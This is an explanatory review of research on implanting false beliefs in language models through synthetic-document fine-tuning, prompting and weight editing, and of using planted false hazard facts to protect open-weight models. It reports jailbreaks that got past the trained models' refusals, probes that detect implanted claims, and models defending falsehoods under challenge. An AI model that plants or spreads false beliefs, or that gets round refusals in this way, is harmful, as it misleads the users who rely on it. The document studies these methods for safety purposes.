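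### What makes the documents work

Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to find out which features affect how strongly the model believes the claim. Belief became much stronger when the documents agreed with the original description and stated the claim clearly. Making them more realistic helped much less. It made no difference whether the people and institutions in the documents were famous, invented or missing. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

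To test the effect of variety, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different prompts were used to generate them. Models trained only on paraphrases of the description did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but they were much less likely to apply the claim to a related problem. A test using only direct questions, such as what the right oven temperature is, would not detect this difference.

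Wang and colleagues originally reported that the revision step greatly strengthened belief, but they issued a correction in June 2025. Because of a bug, the language model had written the first drafts without seeing the description, so some drafts contradicted the description. After they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly, which also suggests that consistency matters more than polish. In another comparison, synthetic documents taught a model about recent true events roughly as well as real articles with the same total number of tokens.

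### Effects on the rest of the model

A model trained only on documents about one claim tends to bring it up where it doesn't belong. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a model trained on false information about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When a user asked for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, the model included the drug's trial results in its advice.

They reduced this by mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages and putting a fixed tag at the start of every synthetic document. The model reads the tag but is not trained to predict it, so it learns to write about the claim mainly when the tag is present. Belief remained strong, although the models still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

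Wang and colleagues found little change in the general abilities of Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o-mini became much worse, which they attribute to the format that OpenAI's fine-tuning service required.

Implanting a claim can also affect related beliefs. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of a model trained to believe that astronomers found a new planet in 2025, which might then also expect astronomy textbooks to change in 2026. In the post's experiments, a model with three billion weights updated related beliefs in the expected direction but also changed unrelated ones. A model with eight billion weights kept unrelated beliefs more stable but did not always update the related ones, so someone questioning it might notice that its answers are inconsistent.

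### Prompting and direct editing

The simplest way to give a model a false belief is to state it in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. Slocum and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 20 system prompts for each claim, all meant to be as convincing as possible, and used the most effective one. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who runs an open-weight model can delete the prompt.

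Parameter editing changes selected weights directly, without training on documents. Slocum and colleagues tested a recent method called AlphaEdit, which treats a matrix of weights, W, as a lookup table. When the model reads about a subject, an earlier part of the model produces a vector k, the key. Multiplying k by W gives another vector, the value, which carries information associated with the subject. In simplified form, AlphaEdit looks for a change Δ that meets two conditions:

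(W + Δ)k = v* and Δk₀ = 0

Here v* is the value that leads to the new answer, and k₀ is the key of any knowledge that should stay the same.

Suppose W turns a vector (x, y) into (2x, 3y). If the key for cake baking is (1, 0), its current value is (2, 0). The developer can change this value to (5, 1) by adding to W a Δ that turns (x, y) into (3x, x). The key (0, 1), for another subject, still gives (0, 3).

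This works well for a single association, such as changing the capital of France from Paris to Rome, but baking advice or the story of a political event consists of many connected claims. Slocum and colleagues split each description into single sentences and edited them into the model one by one. If a sentence was too short, such as one saying only that "the amendment" passed by 52% to 48%, the model could not connect it to the right vote. If a sentence was too long, the key mixed the subject with the rest of the sentence. Adding more rewordings of each claim did not reliably help.

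### What "belief" means and how to test it

Wang and colleagues loosely define belief as behaving consistently with a claim in a wide range of contexts. They leave open whether language models have beliefs in any deeper sense. On this definition, a model believes that cakes should be baked at 450°F if it uses that temperature whenever baking a cake comes up, regardless of its internal workings.

Researchers need several tests, because a model may repeat a claim in one situation and reject it in another. The cake example shows how they differ:

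| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Choose between 350°F and 450°F |
| Open question | Explain how to bake a cake |
| Direct comparison | Read descriptions of both versions and decide which is more likely to be true |
| Practical task | Write code for a smart oven |
| Consequence | Describe the temperature-related safety rules of a commercial bakery |
| Rough estimate | Estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment |
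| Debate | Answer objections from another model over four turns |

The first three are from Wang and colleagues. Slocum and colleagues added the others to test whether the model uses the claim without a reminder and whether it gives up the claim under pressure.

The direct comparison was the hardest of the original tests. Claude 3.5 Haiku, trained on documents claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law, used the false law to solve a physics problem, but identified the inverse square law as correct when given both versions side by side. So whether it "believed" the false law depends on which test one considers more important.

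A language model classifies the longer answers as fitting the false version or the true one. Slocum and colleagues leave out answers that fit neither clearly, which can make belief look more common than it is. If 40 out of 100 answers fit the false version, 10 fit the true one and 50 are unclear, the reported rate is 80%. Leaving out refusals can have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues' rates for open questions about recent events cover only the questions that the models answered. The fine-tuned models refused about 20% of the time and the original models about 50%, often on the grounds that the event was too recent.

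### Which claims and methods held up

Slocum and colleagues tested 24 false claims on Llama 3.3 70B, usually implanting one at a time. They sorted the claims into four groups by how strongly each conflicts with what the model already knows:

| Group | Example | Conflict with existing knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the end of the training data | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None |
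| Events before the end of the training data | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Contradicts some training texts |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Wrong on closer inspection |
| Egregious falsehoods | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic knowledge |

Prompting and synthetic documents both led the model to use most of the claims in practical tasks, when reasoning about consequences and when making rough estimates. The main exception was egregious falsehoods in practical tasks. AlphaEdit did poorly across the tests, and often implanted one part of a story but not a coherent belief.

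Prompting was much less effective under pressure. In one test, the researchers told each model that its recent fine-tuning had taught it something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. The prompted model often returned to the truth, while the model trained on synthetic documents mostly kept the false belief. They got similar results when they asked the models to find the error in a text containing the false claim, and when Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the claim. Some models trained on synthetic documents argued back, citing details from the invented world.

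Egregious claims remained fragile, and a model trained on the inverse cube law could still identify the error when asked to criticise a text about it. Slocum and colleagues could partly predict how well training would implant a claim from the probability the original model assigned to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. On most of their tests, this probability explained close to 60% of the variation between claims. A false laboratory detail is probably closest to the subtle group, since it has to look plausible to a non-expert while contradicting the model's training data.

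No method of extending a model's reasoning consistently weakened its implanted beliefs in tests by Slocum and colleagues. They implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason at length before it answers, and let it use up to 1,200 tokens to think critically. The model changed sides partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Across models with one to 72 billion weights, belief in implanted claims stayed level or increased with size. However, these models had not been trained to question their own beliefs, and Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that future models might be.

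Supplying the truth was more effective than asking the model to doubt itself. When Wang and colleagues described the true version in the system prompt, the models switched to the true answer in multiple-choice questions, but their answers to open questions changed much less. Wang and colleagues did not thoroughly test how a model responds to repeated contrary evidence over a long period of use.

### Reading belief from a model's activations

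A model might repeat a false claim while still representing it internally as false. To look for this, researchers use a truth probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. Wang and colleagues made theirs from 200 pairs of correct and incorrect English–Spanish translations:

d = average activation for true statements − average activation for false statements

The probe gives a new statement with activation h the score d · h, and classifies it as true if the score is high enough. It was right about 95% of the time on simple statements about cities and the sizes of numbers. However, it classified many of the false implanted claims as true and many of the true alternatives as false.

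Slocum and colleagues obtained similar results on this probe with synthetic documents and prompting, except for the most egregious claims. But the prompted models had readily given up their claims when challenged, so passing the probe is only weak evidence that a belief is robust.

In a harder test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and also tested 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, leaving out each subject in turn. The probe classified most of the implanted false claims as false, but for models trained on synthetic documents, it failed on all the events from after the training data ended and on three of the five from before.

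A successful probe may be detecting a trace of the training process rather than disbelief. The implanted true facts were meant to control for this, but may not have done so fully. The synthetic documents contained words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have used this difference. Users can exploit the same quirk without a probe. When Slocum and colleagues asked models whether they had any surprising beliefs, the models often named the implanted claim.

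Neither kind of probe shows that the true answer is gone from the weights. For future work, Wang and colleagues suggest a stricter test, which is to fine-tune the model to tell its implanted beliefs from true ones and check whether it still fails to do so.

### Training on documents labelled false

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether a warning would stop a model from absorbing a claim. They began every document with a statement that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer warning also listed which parts were untrue. Another warning said the document was a fake from "Makebelievistan".

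The warnings weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the rest. When asked, the models could easily identify the documents as unreliable, but they evidently did not use this ability during training. First training a model on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about synthetic document fine-tuning also made no difference.

An instruction to pretend did keep a model from believing false information. The researchers trained the model on conversations that began by telling it that a description was false but that it must act as if it were true. When they tested it without the instruction, the model did not believe the description. The same instruction was less effective at the top of ordinary documents. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it normally answers, though they did not test this explanation directly.

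Wang and colleagues note that current models often express discomfort at the idea of being taught falsehoods, and that models may come to trust people less if the practice spreads. They recommend that developers who use the technique on a widely deployed model disclose this to the model and the public, without necessarily revealing the false claims. Such a general disclosure would probably not undo the training, since even detailed warnings did little to weaken plausible claims.

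### Beliefs set through the prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new training run for each set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that believes whatever claim appears between special tags in its system prompt. Each training example was a tagged claim followed by a document written as if the claim were true. They then tested the model on false claims it had not been trained on.

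An answer counts as belief only if it follows the claim in the prompt and does not name the prompt as its source. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B's rate of belief rose from 9% without training on such claims to 65% after training on 100 of them and 86% after 10,000. The test claims came from the same generator as the training claims, and rates were lower on false facts from two public datasets.

When challenged, the model trained on many claims kept its answers less often than models trained separately on each claim. A simulated user first asked whether the model was sure, then said that authoritative sources stated the opposite. The separately trained models also did better on questions that assumed the true version. The two methods performed similarly on questions about consequences and rough estimates, except for events after the end of the training data, where the model trained on many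 claims tended to say that its information came from the prompt.

Sutradhar and Roger added a second stage of training that rewarded the model for following a claim without mentioning the tag. The model then matched separately trained models on some tests. But the reward was almost the same as the measure of belief, so the model may only have learned to stop revealing the source of the claim.

They therefore also examined its activations with a Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce later. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared much more often when the prompt contained a false claim. In the trained models, they appeared no more often than with true claims. This is evidence against the idea that the trained models still internally represented the claims as false, but counting a few words could miss other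 signs that they did.

Sutradhar and Roger intend the method for safety experiments, not for deployed models. Like any system prompt, it would not protect an open-weight model.

Their comparison also showed that ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning can weaken a model's ability to tell real things from fictional ones. They tested this with 24 real people, places and things and 24 fictional ones. The model trained on many claims kept most of this ability, but models trained on a single claim lost much of it. All of them scored about as well as the original model on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, so a developer who ran only those tests would not notice the damage.

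## Whether false facts protect an open-weight model

A developer could use the same technique to implant false facts about weapons instead of cakes. Wang and colleagues proposed this as a protection against misuse, because someone who gets past the model's refusals would receive misleading information. The idea has two possible advantages over unlearning and filtering. A user may act on a confident wrong answer instead of looking elsewhere, as they would after a refusal or gibberish. And an attacker who fine-tunes the model would have to override the false fact as well as supply the correct one.

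### How much a false belief could slow relearning

Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much extra fine-tuning a false belief might require. Suppose a model has to choose between a true answer and a false one, and gives each a score. If g is the true answer's score minus the false answer's, the probability of the true answer is:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

A model that knows nothing has a g of 0 and chooses each answer half the time. At g = −5, the false answer is about 148 times as probable as the true one. Fine-tuning on the true answer raises its score and lowers the other one, both in proportion to 1 − p, so the scores change fastest when the model is confidently wrong. The training needed to move g from a to b is proportional to:

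(b + eᵇ) − (a + eᵃ)

The training needed to reach an 88% probability of the true answer (g = 2) comes to 8.4 for the ignorant model and 14.4 for the misled model, or 1.7 times as much. Even if the false answer started out 22,000 times as probable as the true one (g = −10), the attacker would need only 2.3 times as much training as for the ignorant model.

In a real model, each answer depends on weights that also store related knowledge, so a false belief could be harder or easier to change than estimated. If the estimate is roughly right, a false belief would lengthen a 17-hour attack to a day or two.

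### A test on four dangerous subjects

Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model, on false information about a biological toxin, an illegal drug, an improvised incendiary weapon and breaking into a high-security laboratory. The trained models still refused when asked directly. When the researchers used a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past refusals) containing 400 examples, the models almost always gave the false information instead of the truth.

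An automated jailbreak search, run for 250 steps, also got past the trained models' refusals, and the models gave the false version every time. This result is harder to interpret because the same search failed against the original model, so there were no true answers for comparison. In separate tests with harmless claims, translating the questions into other languages had little effect on the models' beliefs.

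The experiment shows that implanted falsehoods can withstand clever prompting, the main threat to a closed model. Wang and colleagues did not try to restore the true information by fine-tuning, which is the main threat to an open-weight model, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether the falsehoods would survive it. They describe the experiment as a simplified proof of concept and leave open whether the method would withstand sophisticated attacks.

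They also measured which version the model gave, not whether a person would believe it. In the one answer they published, the incendiary weapon contains orange juice, baking soda and crushed mint leaves. Most adults would probably see that this is useless. To fool someone with scientific training, a developer would need experts to write the false version and to check that it neither works nor creates another danger.

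### False biology documents in late pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues ran a larger test on their filtered models. They expected that if removing hazardous knowledge made a model resist fine-tuning, teaching it wrong information would help further. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote the biology forget set in two ways:

- The subtle version kept basic biology but changed anything at college level or above. It replaced numbers, technical terms and the names of organisms, genes and proteins with wrong ones that a non-expert would find plausible, including some invented words.
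- The blatant version kept the main subject of each paragraph but replaced the hazardous content with school-level vocabulary about the parts of a cell. The result was partly nonsensical.

The team mixed these documents into the final stage of pretraining and then attacked the models. On multiple-choice questions, the models seemed to relearn the true biology slightly more slowly during fine-tuning. The false documents did not improve resistance to the other attacks and sometimes reduced it. They also often raised the filtered models' scores for hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found no convincing evidence that false documents improved on filtering alone, and published this as a negative result.

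The researchers offer two explanations. The documents may have made the models more familiar with biological language and so helped them exploit shortcuts in the test questions. The documents also probably failed to implant coherent false beliefs, because Claude rewrote each passage separately. If two documents replace the same protein's name with different invented words, the model has no consistent claim to learn.

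The rewriting instructions make both explanations plausible. The subtle version kept true introductory biology, so it gave the filtered models back some of the background knowledge that filtering had reduced. Some advanced facts may also have been left in by mistake. O'Brien and colleagues note that false text cannot teach a model correct facts "if done correctly", but experts would need a lot of time to check thousands of rewritten papers.

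In a smaller experiment, the team trained two models with 1.7 billion weights on answers to harmful requests that Claude had rewritten to seem helpful but contain wrong information. This was also largely ineffective against attacks that included 1,218 steps of fine-tuning, while circuit breaking worked. O'Brien and colleagues warn against generalising from such small models.

### Separating the two explanations

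Both explanations may be right, because shortcuts would explain why the scores rose and incoherent documents would explain why the false beliefs did not take hold. To separate them, researchers could continue training four copies of one filtered model, each on the same number of tokens. One copy would get ordinary web text, one harmless biology text, one the separately rewritten papers, and one a set of false documents that agree with each other.

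They would then ask multiple-choice questions in which one wrong option is the implanted claim. An ordinary WMDP score shows only how often the model is right, so it cannot distinguish a misled model from one that is bad at guessing. The pattern of wrong answers can. These invented figures show what 100 questions might look like:

| Model | True answer | Implanted false answer | Two other wrong answers |
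|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing and guesses | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Knows nothing but uses shortcuts | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Believes the implanted claims | 5 | 90 | 5 |

If harmless biology text raised the score as much as the rewritten papers did, the likely cause would be familiarity with the language. If the model chose the implanted answers only after training on the consistent documents, incoherence in the original documents would explain why the original attempt failed. Fine-tuning all four copies on the true papers would then show whether a false belief the model actually holds slows relearning.

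The consistent documents would need to contain far more text than the rewritten papers. The forget set contains about 150 million tokens, since two passes over it used 305 million. Slocum and colleagues usually used 20 million tokens to implant a single claim, so 150 million would cover only seven or eight claims. Implanting one claim for each of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions would take about 25 billion tokens, half the number used in the final training stage. At the prices Slocum and colleagues paid, generating the documents would cost between $20,000 and $100,000.

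A large developer could afford this, and could reduce the cost by covering several claims in each document. But the work on harmless facts does not show that the approach would work here. Slocum and colleagues mostly implanted one claim at a time, and they note that many safety applications may require large systems of connected beliefs.

### Whether implanted facts survive fine-tuning

Few studies have directly tested whether facts implanted with synthetic documents survive later training, and none of the experiments described here settles the question for hazardous knowledge. Wang and colleagues took models that had been implanted with harmless false claims and fine-tuned them on examples of mathematical reasoning. The models' belief in the claims did not fall. This is encouraging for benign fine-tuning, but the maths examples were unrelated to the claims, so the training did not push the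 models to revise them.

*Targeted Insertion, Untargeted Reversal*, Le-Cascarino's project for the training organisation BlueDot Impact, studies the question more directly by implanting claims and then trying to reverse them. It uses only 34 questions, so one answer changes the score by about three percentage points. A developer would need a much larger test, on hazardous subjects or a realistic substitute, before relying on this defence.

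The strongest warning against relying on false facts comes from Deeb and Roger's work on unlearning. One method they tested was training the model on wrong answers, which is a simple way to implant false facts. Fine-tuning then brought back most of what the model had learned in pretraining. Casper and colleagues similarly conclude that knowledge is hard to remove or substantially change once a model has absorbed it.

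Synthetic documents may implant beliefs more deeply than Deeb and Roger's plain wrong answers did. Researchers could check this with the same test, by fine-tuning a model on the truth about half of its implanted claims and asking about the rest. The model might well give true answers to those too, since Slocum and colleagues' harder probe could identify most implanted claims as false. Their study measured how deeply a model holds a belief, though, and they say they did not focus on resistance to adversaries who try to extract the truth.

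Even the measurements of belief are open to dispute. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum that replicates some of Wang and colleagues' results, calls measurement the core problem and suggests that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that are easy to check. An attacker needs only one situation in which the model gives the true answer, so a high average rate of belief in the false fact is weak evidence of protection.

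False facts might work better in a model whose training data was filtered so that it never learned the truth. Fine-tuning would have nothing to uncover, so the attacker would have to supply every correct fact, as with filtering alone, and the false belief might add some delay. O'Brien and colleagues tested this combination, and their only evidence of added delay was a slight one on multiple-choice questions.

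### Supplied text and cross-checking

Filtered models readily use true text in the prompt, but a false belief may offer some protection against it. Wang and colleagues' models often kept the false version when answering open questions, even when the prompt included a correct description. A model that misreads a correct document is less useful to an attacker than one that can explain it. However, the claims were harmless, and Wang and colleagues warn that a model that regularly works with outside information might gradually correct its beliefs.

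Attackers can also compare a model's answers with a search engine, a textbook or another model. If five open models agree and a sixth disagrees, the sixth looks suspicious. Developers could avoid this only by all implanting the same falsehoods, and older models without them would still be available. Wang and colleagues list cross-referencing as an open question.

Cross-checking takes effort, and a novice may not know which source to trust. Someone who can easily find a reliable answer elsewhere also gains little from the model. False facts are therefore most promising for details that are hard to find and hard to test. But a developer would need to know those details to write convincing false versions, so the project, like filtering, would gather hazardous information in one place.

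### Traces in the model's activations

An attacker may be able to discover what a developer implanted without knowing anything about the subject. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, including 20 with implanted false facts. They ran 10,000 ordinary texts through each model and the version from before fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in their activations on the first five tokens. The differences often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it. For a model with false beliefs about baking, the differences pointed to words such as "culinary".

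The researchers gave these activation differences to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had been trained for. With up to five questions to the models, it identified the general purpose in 91% of cases, while an agent without the activation data managed 39%, even with up to 50 questions. The first agent had more trouble with specific details, scoring at least four points out of five on only 30% of the models. For false facts, that score required naming particular claims as well as the subject.

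This method needs a version of the model from before the false facts were added. It still worked when Minder and colleagues compared the final model with the base model, which had not yet been trained to hold conversations. Many developers publish the base model too. If it does not contain the false facts, an attacker can use it, so the developer would have to withhold every clean version or add the false documents during pretraining.

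Mixing ordinary web pages into the training documents hides most of these traces. Adding one page for every ten documents weakened them considerably, and with equal numbers of pages and documents, the agents' average score stayed at or below two out of five. The mixing also weakened the false beliefs in Llama 3.2 1B, but much less in two other models. Minder and colleagues cannot rule out other traces. Slocum and colleagues also mixed in equal numbers, and their models could still often name an implanted claim when asked.

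An attacker who finds a false claim learns which answers to check, but not the true answer. If the question has only two possible answers, the attacker can infer the true one.

### Errors in other subjects and weaker refusals

A developer wants the model to use a false claim consistently, because contradictions could reveal that the claim is false. But consistent use also spreads the error to other answers. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, a false law of gravity affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. A false claim about how a toxin behaves could similarly affect the model's advice on protective equipment or treatment.

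Wang and colleagues checked for such damage by giving college chemistry questions to the models trained on false claims about the toxin and the drug, and scores did not fall. This suggests that the models' general knowledge of chemistry was intact, but a broad exam could easily miss a few wrong answers close to the implanted claims. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* found changes in unrelated beliefs in its smaller model, so developers would need to test neighbouring subjects in detail.

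Training on false facts may also weaken a model's refusals. Wang and colleagues' models fell from 0.96 to 0.90 on HarmBench, a test of how models handle harmful requests, and the researchers call them slightly more harmful. If the score is the share of requests handled safely, failures rose from 4% to 10%. The automated jailbreak that worked only on the trained models is further evidence of this weakening. Training on a falsehood about one weapon could therefore make it easier to get true information about another. In O'Brien and colleagues' models, the false documents seem to have interfered with filtering, since they often raised the scores that filtering had lowered.

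### Harm to honest users

An open-weight model gives the same answers to a poisoner and to a doctor treating a poisoning. Either may rely on a false answer because nothing about it looks wrong. A laboratory safety officer who asks which materials are dangerous together, or an emergency planner who asks how a toxin spreads, could also make a harmful decision based on a false answer. Refusals and unlearning deny these people help too, but after a refusal they at least know to look elsewhere.

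Refusals could limit this harm. Wang and colleagues' models refused direct requests for dangerous information, so most people would see the false facts only after a jailbreak. A developer could also implant falsehoods only about production, which clinicians rarely need to understand, and leave the facts about symptoms and treatment unchanged.

Neither measure is reliable in an open-weight model. The model won't refuse a question about treatment, even if a related false fact affects its answer. People other than the developer may also fine-tune the model to stop refusing, for ordinary or harmful reasons, and publish that version with the false facts still in it. A hospital could then use it for years without knowing that the original developer had deliberately made some of its answers wrong.

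### Whether disclosure would defeat the purpose

Wang and colleagues recommend public disclosure, which would warn attackers as well as clinicians that some of the model's answers are false. The warning would not make the model useful to an attacker, who would still have to find out which answers are false. If a plan depends on ten independent details and the model gets each right 80% of the time, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

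However, the attacker would no longer waste time on a false answer without suspecting it, and would have a reason to check everything or choose another model. A notice that named the affected subjects would protect honest users better, but would also show attackers which subjects to check. Publishing the false claims themselves would give attackers a list of answers to rule out. A developer could restrict that list to verified clinicians and safety staff, but it could leak, as weights do.

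Honest users who see the notice can no longer rely on the model for that subject, so for them it is much like a model that has lost the subject through unlearning. Those who don't see the notice remain at risk. It can easily get lost when people copy and modify the model, and someone who asks a hospital's chatbot for advice may never learn which model it runs on.
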